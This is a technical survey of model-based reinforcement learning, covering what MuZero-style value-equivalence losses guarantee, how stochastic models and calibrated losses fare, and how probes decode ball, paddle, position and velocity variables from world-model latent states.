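Under any grouping that permits optimal planning, a latent state may omit the wall colour. If it only has to preserve values, it may also omit whether a reward of 1 is available now or a reward of 2 comes one step later. Failure to decode variables like these from a latent state isn't evidence of a faulty plan. Failure to decode a variable does count against the latent state when two situations that differ only in that variable require different actions. In Pong, moving the ball from the top of the screen to the bottom often changes which way the paddle should go, so an adequate latent state must keep some information about the ball's position.

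What a latent state may omit also depends on the task. If the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, "left" is worth 1.8 in B but still 1 in A, so an encoder that merged the two states because their values were equal would now be wrong. Bisimulation would not have merged them, and its groups remain valid because its definition doesn't involve the discount factor. A change of reward, however, can make them invalid. If the designers start to reward the agent for reaching a blue wall, an encoder that discarded colour under the old task can't support a good plan for the new one, even if its values used to be accurate.

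## What MuZero's training loss guarantees about its model

MuZero's loss measures only errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. Grimm and colleagues (2021) studied how much value equivalence minimizing such a loss guarantees. They showed that if a simplified version of the loss is small enough, the model's value for the policy that collected the data is close to that policy's true value.

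### A bound for the agent's own policy

Grimm and colleagues replace MuZero's cross-entropy with squared errors, drop the policy loss, and compute value targets from the value network instead of the tree search. The loss at time $t$ becomes

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(y_{t+k}-v_t^{(k)}\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r_t^{(k)}\big)^2\Big]$$

All the data come from one policy $\pi$, and averages weight each state by $d_\pi$, the share of time that $\pi$ spends there. They also assume that the value network's largest error in any state is at most $\kappa$ times its root-mean-square error under $d_\pi$. Then

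$$\big\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\big\rVert_{d_\pi}^2\le ab\;\mathbb E_{d_\pi}[\ell_t],\qquad a=\gamma^K\,\frac{\kappa+\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n},\quad b=a+K+2$$

The left side again measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence for $\pi$, here as a squared error averaged over states.

The proof first shows that the loss limits the gap between average real values and average predicted ones, because the average of a squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error. It then splits the model's error into three parts: the value network's own error, the value mismatch after $K$ steps, and the reward errors. The loss measures the last two directly. It doesn't measure the first, because true values aren't available during training, so Grimm and colleagues bound that error by the network's mismatch with its $n$-step targets, divided by $1-\gamma^n$.

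That division makes the constant large. With $\gamma=0.997$, $K=5$, $n=10$ and $\kappa=1$, its smallest possible value, the product $ab$ is about 4,760. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.1 would then require an average loss below about $2\times10^{-6}$. If the value network's error is concentrated in a state where the agent spends 1% of its time, $\kappa$ has to be at least 10, and $ab$ rises to about 136,000.

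The loss often can't get that small because the targets are random. If they have an irreducible variance of 0.04, the bound only limits the squared error to about 190. Even a deterministic game can produce such variance, because an agent that explores doesn't always play the same moves. The derivation also treats the recorded actions as if $\pi$ had chosen them in response to the model's predicted states, but the agent chose them in response to real states, which matters when chance events occur.

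The bound covers only one policy, which is its largest gap. A model can satisfy it perfectly and still be wrong about every action that $\pi$ never takes, so the bound can't guarantee optimal planning. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a value loss for each. On the 57 Atari games, using 500 million frames instead of the 20 billion in the original online result, the added losses gave a small but significant improvement in the median score. They note that a replay buffer, which keeps trajectories from past policies, may already provide some of the same benefit.

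### Recovering the state of a linear system from costs alone

Researchers have proved more for a much simpler class of environments. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a classical problem in engineering, the state changes by a linear rule, the sensors report a linear function of it, and the agent tries to keep a quadratic cost low:

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t,\qquad o_t=Cs_t+u_t,\qquad c_t=s_t^\top Qs_t+a_t^\top Ra_t$$

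Here $w_t$ and $u_t$ are Gaussian noise. One example is a cart on a spring. Its state is its position and velocity, the sensor reads only the position, and the cost grows with the cart's distance from its rest position. If the matrices are known, the Kalman filter computes the best estimate of the state from past observations and actions, and the best action is a linear function of that estimate.

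Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study an agent that doesn't know the dynamics and never learns to predict observations. It first takes random Gaussian actions for $T$ steps. It then stacks the last $H$ observations and actions into a vector $x_t$ and fits a quadratic function of $x_t$ to the sum of the state costs over the next few steps, as many as the state has dimensions. With suitably scaled coordinates, the expected sum is

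$$\lVert Mx_t\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

where $M$ is the encoder that the agent needs and $Mx_t$ is the latent state. The fit yields the matrix $M^\top M$, which the agent factorises to obtain $M$. To learn the dynamics in MuZero's manner, it fits the same sum of costs one step later as a function of $x_t$ and $a_t$, and factorises again. Finally, it estimates the cost function and solves the standard control equations in the latent space.

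Tian and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the resulting controller's average cost exceeds the optimum with high probability by an amount of order $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier part of the work, published by Tian, Zhang and colleagues in 2022, covered problems of fixed length with matrices that change over time, but did not include MuZero-style learning of dynamics.

The learned latent state is close to the Kalman filter's estimate after an invertible linear transformation. In the cart example, a linear probe could therefore recover the estimated position and velocity, although the agent was trained only on costs. The proof assumes that every direction in the state eventually affects the cost. Velocity does so by changing the cart's later position, but the cart's colour wouldn't affect the cost, so costs alone couldn't train an encoder to keep it.

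Costs depend only on the length of $Mx_t$, so rotating or reflecting the latent space doesn't change them. The encoder and the dynamics function may therefore end up in different orientations. Suppose the true dynamics multiply the first coordinate of a two-dimensional latent state by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. From $(1,0)$, the true next states are $(0.9,0)$ and $(0.81,0)$, with squared lengths 0.81 and about 0.66. A dynamics function that is correct except for an extra quarter turn gives $(0,0.9)$, whose squared length is also 0.81. From there it gives $(-0.45,0)$, whose squared length is about 0.20 instead of 0.66. A loss that checks only one step can't detect the turn, even though the turn makes the second step badly wrong.

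Tian and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment. MuZero avoids it by predicting costs several steps ahead, but that loss involves high powers of $A$ and is hard to analyse. Tian and colleagues instead fit an extra matrix that maps the predicted latent state onto the encoding of the next observation. Their proof therefore relies on comparing the prediction with that encoding, which MuZero's loss does not do.

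The result relies on other simplifications that don't match the real agent. The system must be stable, so that it settles down if left alone, and the random actions must be able to move the state in every direction. *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero*, the 2023 conference version, explains that there is also no reason to predict a policy when actions are random. MuZero instead collects data by playing increasingly well, which leaves much of the environment unvisited. Learning from costs is also inefficient. A history of 20 numbers requires fitting 210 quadratic coefficients, and Tian and colleagues find that their error bounds grow faster with the system's dimensions than those of methods that learn from observations.

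### Chance events and squared errors

In the linear problem, noise adds the same constant to the expected cost in every state, so a model that predicts only averages is still enough to find the best controller. In other environments, a chance event changes which action is best, and the squared error can then be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one.

Suppose the next value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A correct stochastic model samples its prediction from the same distribution, independently of the real outcome. It is wrong by 1 half the time, so its expected squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 is always wrong by 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.25. Training on squared error would favor the second model, which never predicts either real outcome.

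A model that correctly predicts the average reward can still give a plan the wrong value. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an example. After the first move, one of two situations follows with equal probability. In one, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0; in the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that sees which situation it is in can always get 1. A wrong model predicts a third situation, in which both actions give 0.5. On data from random play, the wrong model's expected loss is 0.25, while the true model's is 0.5, so even infinite data would not correct the error. In the wrong model, the best policy gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

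This happens because the loss is computed by running the model on the recorded actions without the states that prompted them. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the opposite error, in which MuZero's deterministic model overestimates a plan. Suppose that an agent who enters a forest meets a teddy bear or a real bear with equal probability, and has learned to hug teddy bears for a reward of 1 and walk away from real ones for 0. Every recorded hug had a reward of 1, so a model given only the actions "enter" and "hug" will predict 1, but the expected reward for entering is 0.5. If staying outside gives a reward of 0.6, an agent that plans with this model will still enter.

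MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in that paper's stochastic tests, partly because the policy prior steers the search away from the misleading branch when that branch's action isn't the most probable one. For example, if teddy bears are rarer than real bears, the prior after "enter" will favour walking away.

### A correction for stochastic models

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, call a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can select a wrong solution even when a right one is available. They trace the problem to one term. For a model that samples its predictions,

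$$\text{expected squared error}=(\text{error of the average})^2+\text{real variance}+\text{model variance}$$

Training can reduce the model variance by making predictions less random than the environment, but no model can change the real variance. The correction draws at least two samples from the model, takes the squared error between the average of their values and the real value, and subtracts an estimate of the variance that sampling adds. With two samples from the correct model in the 0-or-1 example, the squared error averages 0.375 and the subtracted variance averages 0.125, which leaves the real variance of 0.25.

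| Model's prediction | Average prediction | Expected squared error | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 with equal probability (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the original loss is the same for the correct model and for one that always predicts 1. If the probability of 1 rises to 60%, the model that always predicts 1 has a lower error than the correct model, 0.4 against 0.48. The corrected loss depends only on whether the model's expected values are right, so at 50% it is the same for the correct model and for one that always predicts 0.5.

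MuZero also uses this loss to train its value network, which causes a second problem even with a perfect stochastic model. When the model samples the outcome worth 1, the training target still comes from the real episode, which reached the outcome worth 0 half the time, so the targets average 0.5. The same happens when the model samples the outcome worth 0, so the network learns 0.5 for both. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training values in the ordinary way on the states they apply to.

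These problems affect stochastic models, but the original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics function. *λ-models* (2023), a forerunner of the calibration paper, had already warned that extending the loss to stochastic models is not trivial. Voelcker and colleagues find that the loss is calibrated for deterministic models. They also prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic latent model predicts the correct expected next value even in a stochastic environment. But the proof covers only one step and one value function, and it doesn't show that training will find the model. This result isn't enough for Jiang's example, where the best action depends on the outcome.

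Voelcker and colleagues found that, in 1,000 small random environments, correcting the MuZero-style loss for a stochastic model made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic and helped more as they became more random. In tests with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly improved results on the humanoid tasks and changed little on the dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random predictions make it harder for the value network to exploit the model's errors. So the theory explains part of the results, but which kind of model works best depends on the task.

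### What Stochastic MuZero changes

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, a version of MuZero that represents chance explicitly. It splits each transition in two. The agent's action leads from a latent state to an afterstate, which represents the situation after the action but before the environment's random response. In the puzzle game 2048, the afterstate is the board after the player has slid the tiles and before a new tile appears.

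*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) lists the model's five functions. Two are MuZero's encoder and prediction function. One new function computes the afterstate, and another predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each possible chance outcome. The dynamics function then takes the afterstate and one outcome and returns the next latent state. The outcomes are codes from a fixed list. During training, another network uses the next observation to assign a code to what really happened, and an additional loss trains the model to predict the codes' probabilities.

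In the 0-or-1 example, each outcome can have its own code. The dynamics function receives the code of the outcome that occurred, so it can predict 0 or 1 correctly each time, and the squared error falls to 0. The model learns separately that the codes are equally likely. During planning, the search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the search samples a code. A plan can therefore go left after one outcome and right after the other, as Jiang's example requires. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the same tree for a version of AlphaZero.

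Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in the game 2048, comparable to other learning algorithms. Its advantage depends on giving different codes to outcomes that require different responses. If two such outcomes receive the same code, the dynamics function has to average them again. Voelcker and colleagues add that the agent trains its codes with biased gradients, which makes it hard to determine what the loss would converge to. Chance nodes also add branches to the search tree, so the search doesn't reach as far ahead with the same number of simulations.

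### Rare action sequences in deterministic environments

Jiang's other counterexample is deterministic. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and the agent goes left or right at each. In the real environment, both actions lead to the same next state, and only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model's state records every action, and the model predicts the same rewards as the real environment, except that it predicts a reward of 100 if the agent goes right at every step.

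Random play reveals this error only when every move in an episode is to the right, which has probability $2^{-H}$. For $H=30$ that is about one in a billion, so the error would still have a 99.9% chance of going undetected after a million episodes. A planner that uses the model will go right 30 times and earn 0 instead of 1. Every real state occurs in every episode, and each action is taken there half the time, so the data are not sparse in the usual sense. A loss on the next state would expose the error after one move to the right, because the wrong model predicts a new state that never occurs.

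Jiang's version of the loss predicts only rewards and runs the model to the end of each episode. MuZero also predicts values and policies, and unrolls only five steps, so the example doesn't transfer to it exactly. The example still shows that data on every state and action is not enough when the loss depends only on the consequences of whole action sequences. Jiang points out that the example fails if the data must also cover the states that the model itself visits while following the plan. An agent could in principle check this condition, since it can run its own model any number of times.

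### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these theorems predicts how large a trained MuZero's errors are. The bound by Grimm and colleagues needs a much smaller loss than noisy targets usually allow, and the LQG proof doesn't extend to deep networks and games. The counterexamples show that certain failures are possible, but not how often training produces them. Researchers can measure the value error directly by running a policy in both the learned model and the real game and comparing the returns. The most informative policies to test are ones that differ from the agent's own, because a search has to evaluate them and the bound doesn't cover them.

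Except in the LQG case, theory also doesn't determine which features of the environment a latent state represents. Several encoders can reach the same loss, so we can only find out whether a particular trained network kept the ball's position by testing its latent states.

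## Reading true environment variables out of latent states with probes

A latent state for a frame of Pong is a list of several hundred unlabeled numbers. To find out whether those numbers encode the ball's position, researchers train a probe to predict the position from them. They freeze the agent's networks while training the probe, so the training can't change the latent states to make the position easier to predict.

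### Fitting a probe and reading its score

The experimenter first plays many episodes in a simulator and stores each latent state with the variables' true values at that step. Atari games are convenient because the console's memory holds the coordinates of the ball and the paddles. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) turned these memory values into a benchmark, with 35,000 frames for training each linear probe, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

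Most recent studies fit two probes to each variable. The first is a linear probe, which predicts the variable as a weighted sum of the latent state's coordinates. The second is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two small hidden layers, which can also find information that the latent state encodes nonlinearly. If the MLP succeeds where the linear probe fails, the latent state encodes the variable, but not along a single direction.

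The usual score compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the variable's average $\bar s$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average has an $R^2$ of 0. A probe that overfits its training data can do worse than the average on new data, which makes the score negative. The square root of $1-R^2$ gives the typical error as a share of the variable's standard deviation. If a ball's horizontal position is spread evenly over 100 pixels, its standard deviation is about 29 pixels. An $R^2$ of 0.85 then means a typical error of 11 pixels, and an $R^2$ of 0.97 means 5, so a probe with a high score can still be too imprecise for returning a ball.

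Test frames should come from episodes that were not used to train the probe. Consecutive frames of Pong are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put close copies of the test frames into the training set.

Controls show how much of a good score is due to the agent's training. One control shuffles the targets, so that each latent state is paired with the ball position from another frame. A probe trained on these pairs should score 0 or less on real test data, and a higher score means something is wrong with the test. A probe on an untrained encoder shows how much information a network with random weights passes on. A probe on the raw observation shows how easy the variable is to read before any network processes the image.

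A probe that beats all these controls shows only that the latent state contains the information. The agent's policy and value networks have their own weights and may not use the direction that the probe relies on. To test whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to change it in the latent state and see whether the agent's predictions or actions change accordingly.

### Ball and paddle positions in two Atari simulators

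Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tried both kinds of test on two learned simulators of Atari games. One, IRIS, converts each 64×64 frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. The other, DIAMOND, generates the next frame by diffusion, which means that it starts from noise and removes the noise in steps. Both train to predict what the agent will see, so they are closer to Dreamer than to MuZero. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game from Breakout and Pong, took the true variables from the console's memory, and probed every layer. These are the $R^2$ scores for Breakout at the best layer:

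| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe reads the paddle and the score off the raw pixels as well as it does from the simulators, so the near-perfect results for these two variables are not evidence of what the simulators learned. The ball's horizontal position is much easier to decode from either simulator than from pixels, but its vertical position can be decoded only roughly, with a typical error of about 0.65 standard deviations. In Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the screen, probes on both simulators reached 0.97 or more for the ball.

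The comparison with pixels probably exaggerates the simulators' advantage. A 64×64 image has at least 4,096 numbers, and each probe had only 8,000 training frames, so the pixel probe could easily overfit. Its score of −1.31 looks more like overfitting than missing information, since the ball is visible in most frames. The probes with shuffled labels scored about −0.5, which also suggests overfitting. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation but doesn't say whether all frames from an episode were kept in the same fold.

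Most of the information that probes found in IRIS was already present before the transformer. Probes on the tokenizer scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the best transformer layer scored only 0.02 higher. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the same variable and an MLP probe scored 0.91, so someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the layer didn't encode the ball's position.

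To test for use, Zhang shifted the activations $x$ in the middle of the IRIS transformer along the direction that the linear probe had found:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $w$ holds the probe's weights and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. Larger shifts changed the predicted next tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97. At $\alpha=40$, a shift along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as a shift along a ball direction. Zhang takes these results to confirm that the simulator uses the representations.

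That conclusion needs a control that the paper doesn't report. A big enough shift in almost any direction will disturb a network's output, and a bigger shift will disturb it more, so the correlation might be just as high for a random direction. The measurement also captures only how much the prediction changed, not how it changed. A more convincing experiment would shift the representation by the equivalent of ten pixels to the right, then check that the ball in the next predicted frame moved ten pixels to the right while the paddle stayed where it was. Researchers have made more specific interventions like this on the board representation inside a transformer trained on Othello games.

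Zhang also replaced the tokens one at a time. Replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The ranking of tokens hardly depended on whether Zhang substituted zeros, an average or a random token, which makes this result more robust than the shifts. However, both experiments test only what the simulator predicts next, not how an agent chooses actions.

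### Positions and velocities in Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWM

Zhang's variables are positions and scores, all taken from one moment. A planner also needs velocities, which a single image doesn't show. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured both positions and velocities in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. They used three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained one version of each agent on images and another on the true state, with four runs of each version.

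The data came from 1,000 episodes of random but energetic actions. The probes were trained on 80% of the episodes and tested on the other 20%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report average absolute errors as a percentage of the error of a shuffled-target control. The control is an MLP that receives the true state instead of a latent state but trains on shuffled targets, so it learns little more than a typical value to guess. A score of 100% therefore means that a latent state is no more useful than an uninformed guess, and 0% means perfect decoding.

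In most conditions, the errors for positions lay between 0% and 7%, with little difference between image and state versions. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%, and the image versions were consistently worse. On CartPole, the velocity errors were:

| Agent | Trained on true states | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 0.7% | 10.2% |

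A further check shows that the probes' accuracy depends on the information in the latent states. TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three frames at a time. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained them with one frame, which carries no information about speed, the probes' velocity error rose to about 130%.

They also retrained the image versions with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. This is slower than shifting activations, but more relevant to planning because it shows the effect on the agent's reward. With three frames, the velocity error fell to 1.9% in TD-MPC2 and 1.3% in LeWM. TD-MPC2's reward barely changed. LeWM's rose from 151 to 178, while the version trained on true states earned 757. DreamerV3's velocity error only fell from 9.5% to 8.1%, and its reward got worse. So imprecise velocities were a defect in the latent states, but correcting them did little to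 improve behaviour in this setup.

A probe reads a single latent state, so it can't detect an error in the dynamics function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this without a learned model. They gave a planner the exact CartPole simulator and added random noise to the simulator's transitions. The planner's states were the true states, so decoding stayed at an $R^2$ of 1 at every noise level, while the reward fell as the noise grew.

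They repeated the experiment after scrambling the state with a fixed, invertible, nonlinear function. The linear probe now scored poorly even without noise, although the planner had an exact model and all the information it needed. The MLP still scored 1. A low linear score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the state is missing information.

Small differences between probe scores may also matter, even when both scores would normally be considered excellent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWM on CartPole states that they had scrambled to different degrees. The agent solved the task with one layer of scrambling, where the error in decoding position was about 0.5%, but failed with two layers, where the error exceeded 1.5%. The velocity error and the accuracy of rollouts also changed, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger position error caused the failure.

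### Task state and distractors

A latent state may also keep information that makes planning worse. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, added moving distractors to six simulated manipulation tasks. The distractors did not affect anything else. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, they painted a wandering dot and a sliding bar on the scene. In five robot-arm tasks, they added two wobbling grey boxes larger than the objects the robot had to handle.

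They trained four models on about 200 human demonstrations per task, with roughly 42 million parameters each. Their Dreamer keeps the recurrent state-space model and the image reconstruction, but it learns its actions from the demonstrations instead of from imagined rewards. RecWAM, a model of actions and future observations, also works with a reconstruction-based representation. LeWAM is their own extension of LeWM, which trains the encoder to support predictions of the next latent state, the previous one, the action between two frames and the demonstrator's next action. A linear probe with five training runs per model gave these average $R^2$ scores:

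| Model | Trained by reconstruction? | Robot and object state | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Yes | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| RecWAM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LeWM | No | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| LeWAM | No | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The probe with shuffled targets scored 0 or less for every model and task, and the test episodes were new to all the probes.

The averages only partly fit the theory. Dreamer is trained to reconstruct the whole image, so it should keep the distractors in its latent states. It did so in a block-lifting task, where the score for the distractors was 0.81, but in four of the other five tasks the score was 0.07 or lower. Perhaps reconstructing a few moving pixels barely reduced the loss, or perhaps the information was there in a form that a linear probe misses. Hegde and colleagues fitted no MLP probes, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from their results. For LeWAM,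 they also trained an image decoder on the frozen latent states, and the PushT distractors were almost completely absent from the decoded images too.

Dreamer's latent states held more of the task state than LeWM's on average, but not on every task. Dreamer's probe score was higher when the robot had to move a can (0.79 to 0.64), and LeWM's was higher when it had to hang up a tool (0.82 to 0.76). Neither model controlled the robot well. When Hegde and colleagues used any of the four models to search directly over actions, success fell to between 3% and 8%, regardless of probe score. They attribute this to planners exploiting errors in the dynamics model, which a probe on encodings can't test.

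### Equal probe scores and unequal planning

The clearest comparison of probe scores with planning comes from Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. They trained variants of LeWM on PushT with the same data, architecture and planner, changing only the training loss. One variant also had to predict the action that led from one latent state to the next (inverse dynamics). DA-LeWM, their proposed method, had to predict both this action and the demonstrator's action given the current latent state and the goal. A variant with all the prediction heads also had to predict rough stand-ins for reward and value, but its targets used the wrong coordinates of the block, so we can't use it to tell whether training on rewards helps. The last variant lacked the loss term that stops LeWM's encodings from collapsing.

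| Model | Probe $R^2$, state | Probe $R^2$, action | Rank agreement | Success on PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 49.3% ± 12.2 |
| With inverse dynamics | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 64.0% ± 7.2 |
| With all heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 71.3% ± 4.2 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 92.7% ± 1.2 |
| LeWM without collapse protection | −6.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.0% ± 2.0 |

The first four models' probe scores lie within 0.01 of each other for the state and within 0.03 for the action, but their success rates range from 49% to 93%. The probes are therefore no help in choosing among these four, although the collapsed model was easy to identify from its scores.

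A latent state can contain every variable and still lead to bad plans. LeWM's planner picks the actions whose predicted final latent state has the smallest straight-line distance to the encoding of the goal. A linear probe can rescale each direction in latent space, but the planner uses the distances unchanged. Suppose a latent state stores the block's error in centimetres divided by 10 and the pusher's error in centimetres unchanged. A linear probe would score 1 on both variables. Plan P leaves the block 5 cm off and the pusher in the right place, while plan Q leaves the block 1 cm off and the pusher 2 cm off. The real distances from the goal are 5 cm for P and about 2.2 cm for Q, so Q is better. In latent space the distances are 0.5 and about 2.0, so the planner picks P.

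Wang and colleagues state a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose that the encoder multiplies every relevant distance by at least $\mu$ and at most $L$, and that the final predicted latent state is never further than $\epsilon$ from the encoding of what really happens. The planner will then rank plan $i$ above plan $j$ whenever their real costs satisfy

$$\mu\,c_j>L\,c_i+2\epsilon$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 1, so even with perfect predictions the ranking is guaranteed only when one plan is more than ten times as bad as the other. High probe scores don't bound any of the three quantities.

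The "rank agreement" in the table measures the ordering directly. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans, ran them in both the model and the simulator, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and real distance from the goal. The action losses raised it from 0.28 to about 0.41. But this measure doesn't fully explain the results either, because the three models with action losses have nearly the same rank agreement, yet their success rates differ by almost 29 percentage points. Among the best 30 plans at the end of the planner's search, the correlation was close to zero for every model, so no model's predictions reliably separated good plans from slightly better ones.

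There are reasons to be cautious about the 43-point spread. Each model had a single training run, so the uncertainties cover only differences between test episodes. The models had also seen the training data just once. After ten passes DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, and the published result for LeWM is 96%, so much of the spread may come from differences in learning speed. An $R^2$ of 0.90 is also fairly coarse for this task. If the block's angle were spread evenly over a full circle, that score would mean a typical error of about 33 degrees, while success requires an error below 20 degrees. A finer measurement might have separated the models.

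In most other comparisons, too, probe scores are a weak guide to performance. In a navigation task with two rooms, Maes and colleagues found that LeWM matched or beat an earlier joint-embedding model, PLDM, on every probe, though PLDM planned better (Wang and colleagues list success rates of 97% for PLDM and 87% for LeWM). *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared encoders on four Atari games and found a rank correlation of 0.53 between how well probes could read the console's memory variables from an encoder and how well agents built on that encoder performed. For probes that predicted reward, the correlation was 0.78. The difference makes sense if much of what is in the console's memory is irrelevant to playing well.

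*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) is a partial exception. In scenes with one or three balls, its additional training target made the balls' positions harder to decode, and rank correlation also fell. In the two-room task, the same target lowered the linear probe's score but raised the MLP probe's score.

For an agent like LeWM, a very low probe score for a variable that the task requires is a serious warning, at least if an MLP fails too. A high score rules out one cause of bad plans but doesn't test the dynamics or the planner's cost function. MuZero and Dreamer don't choose actions by straight-line distance, and their value and policy networks can rescale a latent state much as a probe does, so they are less prone to the error in the example with plans P and Q. Their networks can still ignore a variable that a probe reads easily, and probing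 won't show whether they do.

### The missing probes of MuZero

No published study seems to have fitted probes to the frozen latent states, either encoded or unrolled, of MuZero or its descendants EfficientZero and UniZero. This gap is surprising because the Atari labels have existed since 2019 and MuZero is the agent whose loss least constrains what its latent states contain.

The closest work uses methods other than probes. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) projects latent states onto a plane, where states with similar values lie together. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decodes latent states into boards and screens, but it trained its MuZero agents with a decoder and a consistency loss from the start. *UniZero* (2024) tests a decoder as an additional training loss. In the last two papers, the extra losses can change what the latent states contain, so the results don't show what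 ordinary MuZero training would have kept.

Among agents with probe results, TD-MPC2 is the most similar to MuZero, and positions were easy to decode from its latent states. But unlike MuZero's loss, TD-MPC2's also trains predictions to match the encoding of the next observation, so we can't assume its good scores apply to MuZero.

A probe study of MuZero would have to test encodings and unrolled latent states separately. The first step is to fit a probe for a variable such as the ball's position to encodings $z_t$, then apply it unchanged to unrolled latent states $z_t^{(5)}$, with the ball's true position five steps later as the target. If the probe fails, the dynamics function may have lost the position or may represent it differently, as with the quarter turn in the linear example. A second probe, fitted to the unrolled latent states, can distinguish these cases. If it succeeds, the position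 information has survived and only its coordinates have changed. MuZero's loss permits this as long as the prediction function $f$ can predict accurately from both kinds of latent state.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted probes to the encodings of Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on CartPole, then used the probes to decode entire rollouts. For the versions trained on images, the decoded pole and cart diverged from the real ones within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

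## How imagined latent states drift from encoded observations

The decoded CartPole rollouts of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider make drift visible. Drift is the growing difference between the latent states that the dynamics function predicts and the ones the encoder computes once the real observations arrive. To measure it, researchers take a recorded stretch of play and turn it into two sequences:

$$\text{encoded: } z_t,\; z_{t+1},\; z_{t+2},\dots \qquad\qquad \text{unrolled: } z_t,\; z_t^{(1)},\; z_t^{(2)},\dots$$

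Both sequences follow the actions the agent actually took, but the unrolled sequence uses no observations after time $t$. In a deterministic environment, a perfect model would make the two sequences identical. When outcomes are random, a correct model can predict one that didn't occur, so a single rollout isn't a fair test. Dreamer samples part of its latent state even in deterministic environments, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 sampled rollouts for each of its predictions.

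### Latent distance, decoded images and predictions

The simplest measure of drift is the distance $\lVert z_t^{(k)}-z_{t+k}\rVert$, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose one coordinate of MuZero's latent state is always 0 in the output of the encoder $h$ and always 1 in the output of the dynamics function $g$, and neither $g$ nor the prediction function $f$ uses this coordinate as input. Every unrolled latent state is then at least 1 away from the matching encoding, yet all the predicted rewards, policies and values can agree exactly. Conversely, in a game like Pong, two almost identical latent states should have very different values if a tiny difference in the ball's position decides whether the paddle reaches it.

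Researchers therefore also compare what other networks compute from the two vectors. A decoder can turn each vector into an image, and $f$ can compute a policy and a value from each. Differences between the vectors don't show up in these comparisons if the network doesn't use them. That is useful for judging the agent's decisions, but an image decoder may itself be inaccurate.

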